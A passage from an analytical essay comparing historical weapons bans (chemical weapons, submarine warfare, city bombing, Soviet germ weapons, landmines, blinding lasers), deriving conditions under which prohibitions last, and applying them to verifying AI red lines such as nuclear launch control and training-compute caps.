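The ban on possession matters as much as the inspections, because a member can no longer keep a lawful arsenal ready for a sudden breach. But members also gave up the threat of answering gas with gas, which had restrained Germany in 1943. Deterrence now depends on whether other governments will impose sanctions, use conventional force or isolate the offender.

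The drafters also had to deal with toxic chemicals that have ordinary uses. They defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a suitable type and quantity. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Police may use tear gas to control a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The definition covers substances nobody has invented yet, but it makes some breaches depend on the owner's intent.

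Members declare their weapons, their production sites and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Three lists rank these chemicals by risk, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on the third list because manufacturers use it to make plastics. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared plants to check that production matches the owner's reports. The revised budget for 2027 pays for 241 of these inspections, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most go uninspected in a given year.

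Undeclared sites can be checked through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. No member used this power in the Convention's first 25 years, even against Syria. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is little evidence of how well the power works because nobody has used it.

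### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies earned almost nothing from poison gas, so the ban cost them little. They worried more about inspections, which could expose trade secrets. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan worked with the negotiators for years. Companies opened plants for trial inspections and helped shape the rules on confidential information. They also wanted to repair the industry's reputation after the news about companies that had supplied Iraq.

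The Convention's trade limits also gave chemical companies a commercial motive to support it. Since 2000, it has forbidden member countries to trade chemicals on its second list with countries outside the Convention. It also requires them to get assurances about the final use of chemicals on its third list before exporting them to those countries. A company whose government stayed out would lose customers. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry association lobbied for it and warned that staying out could cost its member companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

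Britain's sugar planters lost business to competitors who ignored the ban on the slave trade, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the companies that risked losing business were those whose governments refused to join. This worked because the banned products were a negligible part of what chemical companies sold. An AI developer that had to give up the capability its customers most wanted would have much less reason to cooperate.

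### An almost universal ban

The Convention has 193 members. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, though Israel has signed but not ratified it. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) observes that gas was once feared as a weapon of the powerful and has since become a mark of pariah status. Syria had stayed out for years, saying it needed a deterrent against Israel's suspected nuclear arsenal.

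In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so the two countries had owned almost all of the total. The United States took 26 years instead of the ten it was supposed to take, but it did finish the job under international supervision.

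This is better evidence of commitment than a promise not to use gas, because both countries gave up something they could not quickly replace. But it also fits the view that great powers renounce weapons they no longer need, since both kept nuclear weapons and large conventional forces. The figure covers only what governments admitted to having.

### Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, Barack Obama warned that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line" for the United States. On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into the Damascus suburbs known as Ghouta. The United States counted more than 1,400 dead. Obama replied to critics, "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line." Price notes that the attack moved the United States to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

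President Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them, then called them off when Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to disarm Syria. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013 to avoid the strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out in 2014 and destroyed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

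The threat of a limited air strike led Syria to give up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the strike itself could not have removed. Obama's critics thought he had let Syria escape punishment. The deal later proved weak, because Syria had kept some of its weapons. It also began dropping chlorine, which it could obtain for civilian purposes.

On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the attack had been launched from. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The first strike did not stop the attacks. The OPCW has not attributed any attack after Douma to the Syrian government, but that is weak evidence that the second strike worked, because Assad's forces had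 retaken Douma and were winning the war, so they had less use for gas.

A joint UN-OPCW body investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. By January 2026, its investigators had issued five reports identifying those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. They blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group.

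The formal penalties came slowly. In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind three attacks in March 2017. Syria did neither. In April 2021 a two-thirds majority of the members suspended its vote and barred it from holding OPCW offices, the first time any member had received this penalty, according to the Oman Observer's *Syria stripped of rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. In 2023 the members voted to curb chemical exports to Syria, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Watchdog Votes to Curb Chemical Exports to Syria* reported. These penalties had little effect on a government that was already under heavy sanctions and had Russian protection.

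After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, inspectors gained access that he had refused them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW has information on more than 100 others. Inspectors had found 26 problems in the declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open. AP (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026.

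The new government has since declared another production facility and two storage sites, handed over more than 100,000 documents and detained 18 suspects, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the government destroyed 42 bombs, all empty, under OPCW supervision, the first such destruction inside Syria since 2014.

Verification partly worked under Assad. Inspectors knew for years that Syria's declaration was false, but they could not search for the missing weapons without the cooperation of the government that had hidden them. The other members of the convention also knew, but they had no penalty left that would change Assad's mind.

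Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* that the executive council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 sponsors. The original terms had required Syria to settle every open question first. Members relaxed them in November 2025 so that the council could take partial progress into account, and recorded that this set no precedent. They loosened a penalty without permitting anything the ban forbids. A new government that exposes its predecessor's weapons also has more reason to continue if it gets something in return.

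### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury after being exposed to Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian operatives, and Russia denied involvement. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it.

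Five months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. If the British account is right, Russia had kept a nerve agent it did not declare. Inspectors who verify the destruction of thousands of tonnes have little chance of finding a hidden amount just large enough to kill one person. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent in 2020, and considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024.

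The response to Salisbury was stronger than anything Iraq had faced. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the European Union created a sanctions list specifically for chemical weapons. In 2019 the Convention's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to its list of the most dangerous chemicals. The change tightened the Convention after a breach, but Navalny's poisoning the next year suggests it did not deter the people Britain accuses.

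### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of using mostly milder chemicals, but on a far larger scale. According to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts, and soldiers who come out for air are exposed to artillery and other drones. The gas seldom kills by itself but helps ordinary weapons kill, much as gas did in the First World War.

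In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated". That November the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second report in February 2025 confirmed CS in three more incidents. For the third report, *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (OPCW, 2025), the team interviewed six people, checked the dates on photographs and messages, and again found CS in grenades, soil and plants. The visits established which chemical was present, but the OPCW has not said who used it.

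Ukraine tried to fill that gap with a national investigation, which it sent to all members in November 2026. Investigators traced a grenade dropped near Illinka in September 2024 from a Russian state defence plant through a military arsenal to the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW confirmed that the procedures met its standards, which does not amount to endorsing the conclusion about Russia. Thirty-four countries and the EU then called on Russia to stop and on the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported.

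Russia denies all the accusations against it, and in July 2025 its diplomats told TASS that the OPCW's reports had no real basis. On 24 November 2026 its envoy in The Hague accused Ukraine of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, according to AiF's *Россия регулярно передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов*. The United States had made the same accusation against Russia in May 2024, when it imposed sanctions. The OPCW's published findings on Ukraine concern CS, a tear gas.

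Russia probably violated the ban in Ukraine, but no neutral body has established that it did. The grenades were collected at Ukrainian positions, the OPCW found the chain of custody sound, and Western governments with their own intelligence agree with Ukraine that Russia was responsible. Those governments also support Ukraine in the war, which is a good reason to want the OPCW to determine responsibility itself.

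### Erosion, or a norm at work

When Price wrote in 2013, Ghouta was the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict for about 25 years. Since then, the Syrian government has used gas repeatedly, the Islamic State group has used mustard gas, and Russia has been accused of poisoning people in peacetime and gassing soldiers in war. Britain is also concerned about reports of systematic use in Sudan. In November 2026, its representative told the other members that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since the Convention was signed. On this reading, the prohibition is eroding because each breach without an adequate response makes the next one easier.

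Those who think the ban still holds can point to how accused governments behave. Assad denied his attacks and Russia denies its own, whereas Aziz admitted Iraq's. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons, which would be pointless if nobody cared about their use. In November 2026, OPCW members refused Russia a seat on the executive council for the fourth time, giving it 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). The EU has extended its chemical weapons sanctions until 2031. Price argues that a norm stays valid only if someone upholds it after a violation, and on this evidence many governments still do.

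A government's denial of a breach doesn't show that the rule still affects what its army does, because the government will deny the breach as long as admitting it would be embarrassing. The army's conduct after a penalty is better evidence. Ukraine counted more than 6,900 chemical incidents in the two years to February 2025, or about 290 a month, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025). By the end of November 2026 it had counted 14,189, which implies nearly 350 a month after February 2025. These are one belligerent's figures, and better reporting may explain some of the increase. Even so, they give no sign that sanctions and lost elections have made Russian commanders more careful.

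A second sign of the norm's strength is whether breaches grow more serious or spread. If the norm still restrains armies, those using tear gas should not move on to nerve agents, and other countries should not start using tear gas in battle. No government is known to be rebuilding a large chemical arsenal, and the confirmed battlefield findings in Ukraine are of tear gas. It would be a bad sign if another army issued gas grenades for trench fighting, and a worse one if it openly defended them as lawful.

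The actions of the ban's supporters also matter, because condemning a violation takes little effort. Only 34 of the OPCW's 193 members signed the November statement on Ukraine. The OPCW is short of money because members, above all the United States, have not paid their dues on time. Its director-general has warned that it may have to cut back core activities, including its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. It would be evidence that the ban is recovering if governments paid for the inspectors and backed a formal attribution of chemical weapons use in Ukraine, even when this was inconvenient.

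The evidence so far suggests that the prohibition on large arsenals has held well, but the prohibition on tear gas in war is much weaker. States that use nerve agents still hide it. If Ukraine's account is broadly right, a major army has used tear gas for years as a routine tactic and has not yet faced consequences severe enough to make it stop.

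## Bans that collapsed and the conditions that separate them from bans that lasted

The bans on the slave trade and on chemical weapons largely held, which makes them encouraging precedents but also a biased sample. A feature they share, such as a rule that everyone understood, may be just as common among bans that failed, in which case it can't explain why some last. Four bans that failed, each under a different pressure, help correct for this.

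### Submarines and merchant ships

The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* notes that some states saw the military value of submarines in 1899 and refused to prohibit them. Governments tried to regulate their use instead. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that complying left a submarine vulnerable to even a lightly armed merchant ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, then gave up, and its submarines sank more than 5,000 ships.

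The naval powers nevertheless renewed the requirement in a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, which Germany also accepted. Under the text, quoted in Goodman's *The Ethics of War and the Law of the Sea*, a warship could not sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety", unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The rule was clear and bound all the major navies, and a breach was hard to hide because it left a missing ship and often survivors.

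The rule collapsed anyway. Germany dropped its restrictions in stages during the first year of the Second World War, while the United States dropped its own at once. Theatrum Belli's *Du protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* reports that the Pacific fleet was ordered to wage unrestricted submarine warfare a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The order drew on an existing plan, and American staff officers were convinced that Japan would ignore the limits too.

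After the war the Allies charged Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, with breaking the 1936 protocol. The judges at Nuremberg found that he had, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches. Their reason was that Britain had ordered its forces to sink ships on sight in one area and the United States had done so across the Pacific.

Navies were under military pressure to break the rule, because obeying it meant giving up surprise, the submarine's main advantage, against island enemies that depended on imports. Lin (2017) expects that the laws of war might fail in the same way if obeying them makes armies less effective once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere.

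### The bombing of cities

The Hague rules of 1907 forbade the bombardment of "undefended" cities. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be, so a city could count as defended and still be helpless. When war began in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the governments involved not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

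At first Britain and Germany bombed only military targets in each other's territory. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear of retaliation, not respect for the law. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side showed any restraint after that.

The accident better explains when the ban collapsed than why. German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, whose defenders could not retaliate in kind, and British bombers had been attacking industry in the Ruhr since May 1940. After the retreat from Dunkirk, Britain had few other ways to strike Germany. Both governments expected to gain more from bombing cities than from using gas.

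Retaliation had helped to keep gas off the battlefield, but it ended the restraint on bombing. The two sides had kept their bombers and agreed only on where not to drop bombs, so a crew that got lost at night could break the agreement by mistake. The victims could not tell such a mistake from a deliberate attack. One false alarm is also enough to end a red line permanently in the simple repeated game.

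### The secret Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had given up its own in 1969, partly because officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, but it expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

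In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Other governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites President Boris Yeltsin's later acknowledgement as an example of a party admitting a violation.

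Soviet leaders could expect a secret advantage with little risk of discovery. Fear probably also contributed, since scientists who defected said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. Neither government could have proved its innocence, because the Convention permits work on dangerous germs for protective and peaceful purposes, so even a laboratory full of anthrax might be lawful. The same problem remains today. Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations and that Russia accuses the United States.

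### Landmines and cluster munitions on Russia's border

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. A 2008 convention does the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre counted both as successes, partly because the bans apply in all circumstances.

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that a likely invader would use against them. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining the ban in 2012.

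All five countries left the mine ban legally, by giving notice and waiting for the notice period to end. They left because they thought they had become more likely to need mines, not because mines had become more effective. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, but its border is much shorter than Finland's. About 160 countries remain in the ban, so it has not collapsed as the submarine rule did, but it failed to keep the members with the strongest reason to want mines.

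### Blinding lasers

Governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons meant to blind people, before any army relied on them. The temptation to use them was small, although a Chinese manufacturer was already offering a portable laser for sale that could damage eyes. The protocol prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors. Lamberth and Scharre, who judge the ban successful so far, note that it sets no limit on technical features such as power, so the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

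The ban on blinding lasers probably lasted partly because it was adopted early. As Lamberth and Scharre argue, militaries give up a weapon more easily before they rely on it for defence. They list other bans adopted in advance, including those on placing nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed. But blinding lasers also add little to what bullets can already do, and many people find the injury especially cruel. An early ban on a weapon that armies expected to win wars with might not have lasted.

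### Seven conditions

The successes and failures suggest seven conditions that might help a prohibition last:

1. **Low gain:** crossing the line brings little that a party cannot get by other means.
2. **Clear line:** the parties can tell which acts are forbidden.
3. **Detection:** others can discover a breach.
4. **Punishment:** someone is able and willing to make the offender pay.
5. **Common rule:** the limit binds all the competitors that matter.
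6. **Stigma:** crossing the line brings shame at home and abroad.
7. **Institution:** a permanent body responds to breaches.

The table applies them to eight cases. The first four prohibitions lasted, at least in the respect named, and the other four failed.

| Case | Low gain | Clear line | Detection | Punishment | Common rule | Stigma | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1807–67 | no | yes | partly | weak states only | late | mainly in Britain | partly |
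| Gas between great powers, 1939–45 | mostly | yes | mostly | yes | in effect | partly | no |
| Large chemical arsenals since 1997 | yes | mostly | partly | partly | nearly | yes | yes |
| Blinding lasers since 1995 | yes | partly | partly | no | mostly | yes | no |
| Submarine attacks, 1936–45 | no | yes | yes | weak | yes | partly | no |
| City bombing, 1939–40 | no | no | partly | yes | in effect | partly | no |
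| Soviet germ weapons, 1972–92 | no, to Soviet leaders | partly | no | no | on paper | abroad only | no |
| Mines on Russia's border, 2025–26 | no | yes | mostly | no | no | partly | partly |

These judgements are based on the sources below, and the conditions are numbered as in the list. Many of the judgements are inferences from a source's evidence, not the source's own conclusions.

| Case | Sources for each condition |
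|---|---|
| Slave trade | 1, 4, 6: Kaufmann and Pape; 2: the 1807 Act; 3: Domingues da Silva and colleagues; 5, 7: Martinez |
| Gas | 1: Devereaux; 2: Zanders; 3: Overy; 4: von Hippel; 5: Moon; 6: Price and Dorsey; 7: NTI |
| Chemical arsenals | 1: Devereaux; 2: Lamberth and Scharre; 3, 5: OPCW; 4, 6: Price; 7: Trabucco |
| Blinding lasers | 1, 2, 6: Lamberth and Scharre; 3, 4, 5, 7: the 1995 protocol and its membership |
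| Submarine attacks | 1: Lin; 2, 5, 6, 7: Goodman; 3: Lieber Institute; 4: Theatrum Belli |
| City bombing | 1 to 6: Lamberth and Scharre; 7: the Hague rules of 1907 |
| Soviet germ weapons | 1, 5, 6: Finke; 2, 4: the 1972 Convention; 3, 7: Trabucco |
| Mines | 1: the withdrawing governments; 2, 3, 6: Lamberth and Scharre; 4, 5, 7: the 1997 Convention and its membership |

### Which conditions matter most

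A low gain from breaking the ban comes closest to separating the bans that lasted from those that collapsed. In all four that collapsed, a party thought that crossing the line would bring it something important. Among the bans that lasted, only the one on the slave trade held against a large gain, and it took a dominant navy and sixty years of political commitment.

The reasoning is circular if the breach itself is the only evidence that a party valued the forbidden act. Evidence from before the breach is more convincing. For example, some states refused to ban submarines in 1899 because they saw the weapon's military value. The Soviet case is harder, since the American and Soviet governments valued germ weapons very differently. The condition therefore depends on what each party believes it can gain from the forbidden act, and a ban can fail because one party's belief is wrong.

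A ban can last even when breaking it would bring a large gain, but it then apparently needs punishment severe enough to outweigh that gain. In the repeated game, a smaller temptation or a heavier penalty can make up for slow detection. In the original example, the line held as long as the rival noticed a breach within six periods. If the temptation drops from 5 to 3.5, the rival can take 15 periods. If the temptation stays at 5 but a harsher response reduces the breacher's payoff from 1 to −3, the rival can take 13.

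Detection matters mainly because punishment and stigma depend on it. Nobody could punish the Soviet Union for a programme they could not prove existed, and the Soviet public could not object to something it had never heard of. But detection did not save the submarine rule, because the breaches were already well known and no one could make the offenders stop.

Almost every lasting ban drew a clear line, but so did two of the failed ones. A clear line is probably close to necessary, because others have to recognise a breach before they can respond to it, but it gives nobody a reason to comply. A line can be clear even if the rules are complicated. Lamberth and Scharre cite the complicated American-Soviet nuclear arms treaties, which worked for years between two parties in peacetime. In war, however, complete bans have mostly done better.

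Whether a ban needs rivals to join it seems to depend on the kind of competition. Britain kept its ban on the slave trade for decades while its rivals profited, because the ban cost it money but did not threaten its security. Finland and its neighbours were unwilling to accept a similar disadvantage in their defence. Which countries join matters more than how many. Most of the world had joined the mine ban, but Russia, the one country these five feared, had not.

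Stigma can apparently replace formal punishment when governments have little to gain from breaking a ban, as with blinding lasers, but it has not been enough to stop a government that expected a decisive advantage or feared defeat.

Of the conditions that accompanied lasting bans, institutions are the most likely to have been present without causing the success. Gas stayed off European battlefields with no institution to enforce the ban, and the mixed courts did less to end the slave trade than British gunboats in Brazilian ports. Institutions may matter more after a breach. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, uses the ban on torture to argue that violations can help develop a norm when international institutions respond to them. States added Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Salisbury poisoning, which fits this argument, although the tighter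 rule has not stopped all further poisonings.

### Desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre reach similar conclusions with fewer factors. They attribute the success of arms control to its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes its cruelty, harm to civilians and potential to destabilise international politics. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries an agreement needs.

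Lamberth and Scharre illustrate the role of desirability by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet states have renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to them politically. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. This agrees with the eight cases and is bad news for anyone who wants to ban the most powerful technologies.

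They also treat reciprocity as central. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". By this standard, Britain's campaign against the slave trade was highly unusual.

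The bombing of London is a good reason to add an eighth condition to the seven: the ability to comply. Governments do not fully control their armed forces, so a rule that people can break by accident is harder to keep. Limits on how AI systems behave are probably harder to keep too, because a developer can break one by accident.

Lamberth and Scharre also find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. A treaty can still help governments coordinate by making clear what they expect of each other.

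### Whether norms die

Political scientists disagree about whether a prohibition is dead once states stop obeying it. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) studied six cases in which states contested an established norm. They argue that a challenge succeeds when the challengers are stronger than the norm's defenders. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm dies if its surroundings change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower meaning.

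This theory fits the submarine rule well. The text was too exact for navies to claim they were following it when they sank ships without warning. The theory also helps explain the landmine withdrawals. The ban's precision made it easy to follow in peacetime but hard to adapt when the danger from Russia grew. It has no exception for a threatened border, so a government that wanted one had to leave. But a looser rule would have had its own problem, since almost any government could claim an exception for threatened borders.

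Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that the submarine norm did not die. In their view, norms become obsolete, change or give way to others, but seldom "cease to exist in any form", and even widespread violations do not prove that a norm is dead. The 1936 protocol has never formally expired, so the norm survives by that definition. But the definition is too generous for a red line, which fails at its purpose if it survives on paper but stops nobody who is tempted to cross it.

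*Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a case or what it requires. Such disputes are normal and often make the norm clearer. In a dispute over validity, a party denies that the norm should bind anyone, and if this continues, others stop treating violations as violations. In the paper's first example, arguments over the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should act against mass atrocities, mostly concerned its application and strengthened it. In the second, arguments over the ban on commercial whaling shifted from its application to its validity and weakened it.

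The landmine withdrawals may weaken the norm against mines more than the Soviet germ weapons programme weakened the norm against biological weapons, although the Soviet programme was far more dangerous. The Soviet Union kept claiming to support the ban while secretly violating it. The Biological Weapons Convention survived the programme's exposure and now has 189 members. The five governments that left the mine ban said openly that it no longer suited countries in their position, and other governments may use the same argument.

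A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), tests the theory on six cases. It confirms that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their validity, but stay strong when the dispute is over application and does not become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, challengers moved on to disputing validity because they thought international institutions treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead. The seven conditions do not include power or fairness, although the table reflects Britain's power through its ability to punish.

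Some of this disagreement arises because scholars measure a norm's strength differently. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that they judge a norm by its legal and institutional form, by how far states comply with it, or by whether states endorse it in their statements, and often reach competing conclusions. For example, the submarine rule was strong in law in 1939 but very weak in practice by 1941.

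### How treaties let members leave

A government that wants to cross a line can change the rule, break it secretly or leave. Most arms treaties allow members to leave. A common withdrawal clause requires a government to give notice and declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, the general law of treaties normally lets members leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so.

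Finke examined the exit clauses of treaties on arms and the environment as models for an agreement to limit AI. The clauses mostly deal with members that want to leave early, and none specifies when the treaty has achieved its goal and should end. The table combines examples from this survey with the two treaties on mines and cluster munitions.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
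| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | two years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | three months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | three months | nobody |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | six months | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | six months | Lithuania |
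| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | one year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | one year | nobody |

Finke gives the notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.

An exit clause makes joining safer, because a government that misjudges the risk can leave legally. The notice period also gives the other members time to respond. These advantages apply only when members leave openly. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but a public exit would have alerted its rivals and destroyed the advantage it wanted. Finland and Poland had reason to leave the mine ban openly, because mines deter an invader better if the invader knows about them. Governments that gain from violating a ban in secret are therefore the least likely to use an exit clause, and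 they are the ones that most need to be caught.

Some treaties make it harder to leave in wartime. A member of the Mine Ban Convention that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to prevent governments from leaving when they would be most tempted to use mines. But the clause also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, could not withdraw while the fighting continued. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation, which the text does not provide for.

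Finke considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system. The treaty would run for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

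The four-month withdrawal period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty suddenly began to catch up, members could leave before it overtook them. Finke calculates that the period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

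That reasoning reflects the interests of the member that wants to leave. Those that stay would prefer a longer notice period, because four months may be all the time they have to negotiate, impose penalties or prepare to race. If the leaver had secretly prepared during the notice period, the remaining members would have even less time. The right length depends on whether members fear an outsider or each other more.

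### The limits of eight cases

Even if each of the seven conditions is simply present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, and the eight cases cover at most eight of those. The cases are also not independent. The Chemical Weapons Convention built on the Geneva Protocol, and Lamberth and Scharre think the mine ban made the cluster munitions ban possible. The conditions themselves come partly from the same history that the table uses to test them, so a fairer test would use bans that didn't help suggest them.

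Each outcome usually had several causes. Gas was moderately useful, widely detested and likely to bring retaliation, and the record of the Second World War does not show which of these would have been enough by itself. Choosing different cases could also change the result. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 despite their enormous power, and someone who credits a taboo for this would give stigma a much higher rating than it has in the table.

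The bans that look most successful may be the least informative, because they prohibit things that states hardly wanted. Lamberth and Scharre's list of bans agreed in advance includes one on military bases on the moon, where no government has yet had much use for a base. The ban on blinding lasers is a slightly better test, since at least one manufacturer had a product to sell. Among bans on things that states did want, the main success is the ban on the slave trade, whose strongest supporter also had the world's strongest navy.

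## Whether breaches of an AI red line can be defined and detected in time

A government can respond to a breach only if it recognises the act as forbidden and learns of it before the offender has gained what it wanted. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for particular substances and the equipment that makes them. AI is software that runs on chips also used for ordinary work, so inspectors have less to look for, though how much less depends on the red line.

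### What an inspector would look at

To check that no AI system controls a nuclear launch, an inspector would have to examine the software, communications and procedures that connect a country's warning sensors to its missiles. A system that can send a launch order without a human decision is a clear breach. But a government seeking a faster response could give an officer two minutes to approve whatever strike the system recommends, and still claim to comply. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an adversary could observe what role AI plays in nuclear command. Even if a government let inspectors in, it could change the software after they left, much faster than it could build another missile.

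A limit on training is easier to define. Developers train a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), on specialised chips. A rule can set a maximum for each training run, and any run above it is a breach, whatever its purpose. An inspector would count chips, measure electricity use and compare both with the training records.

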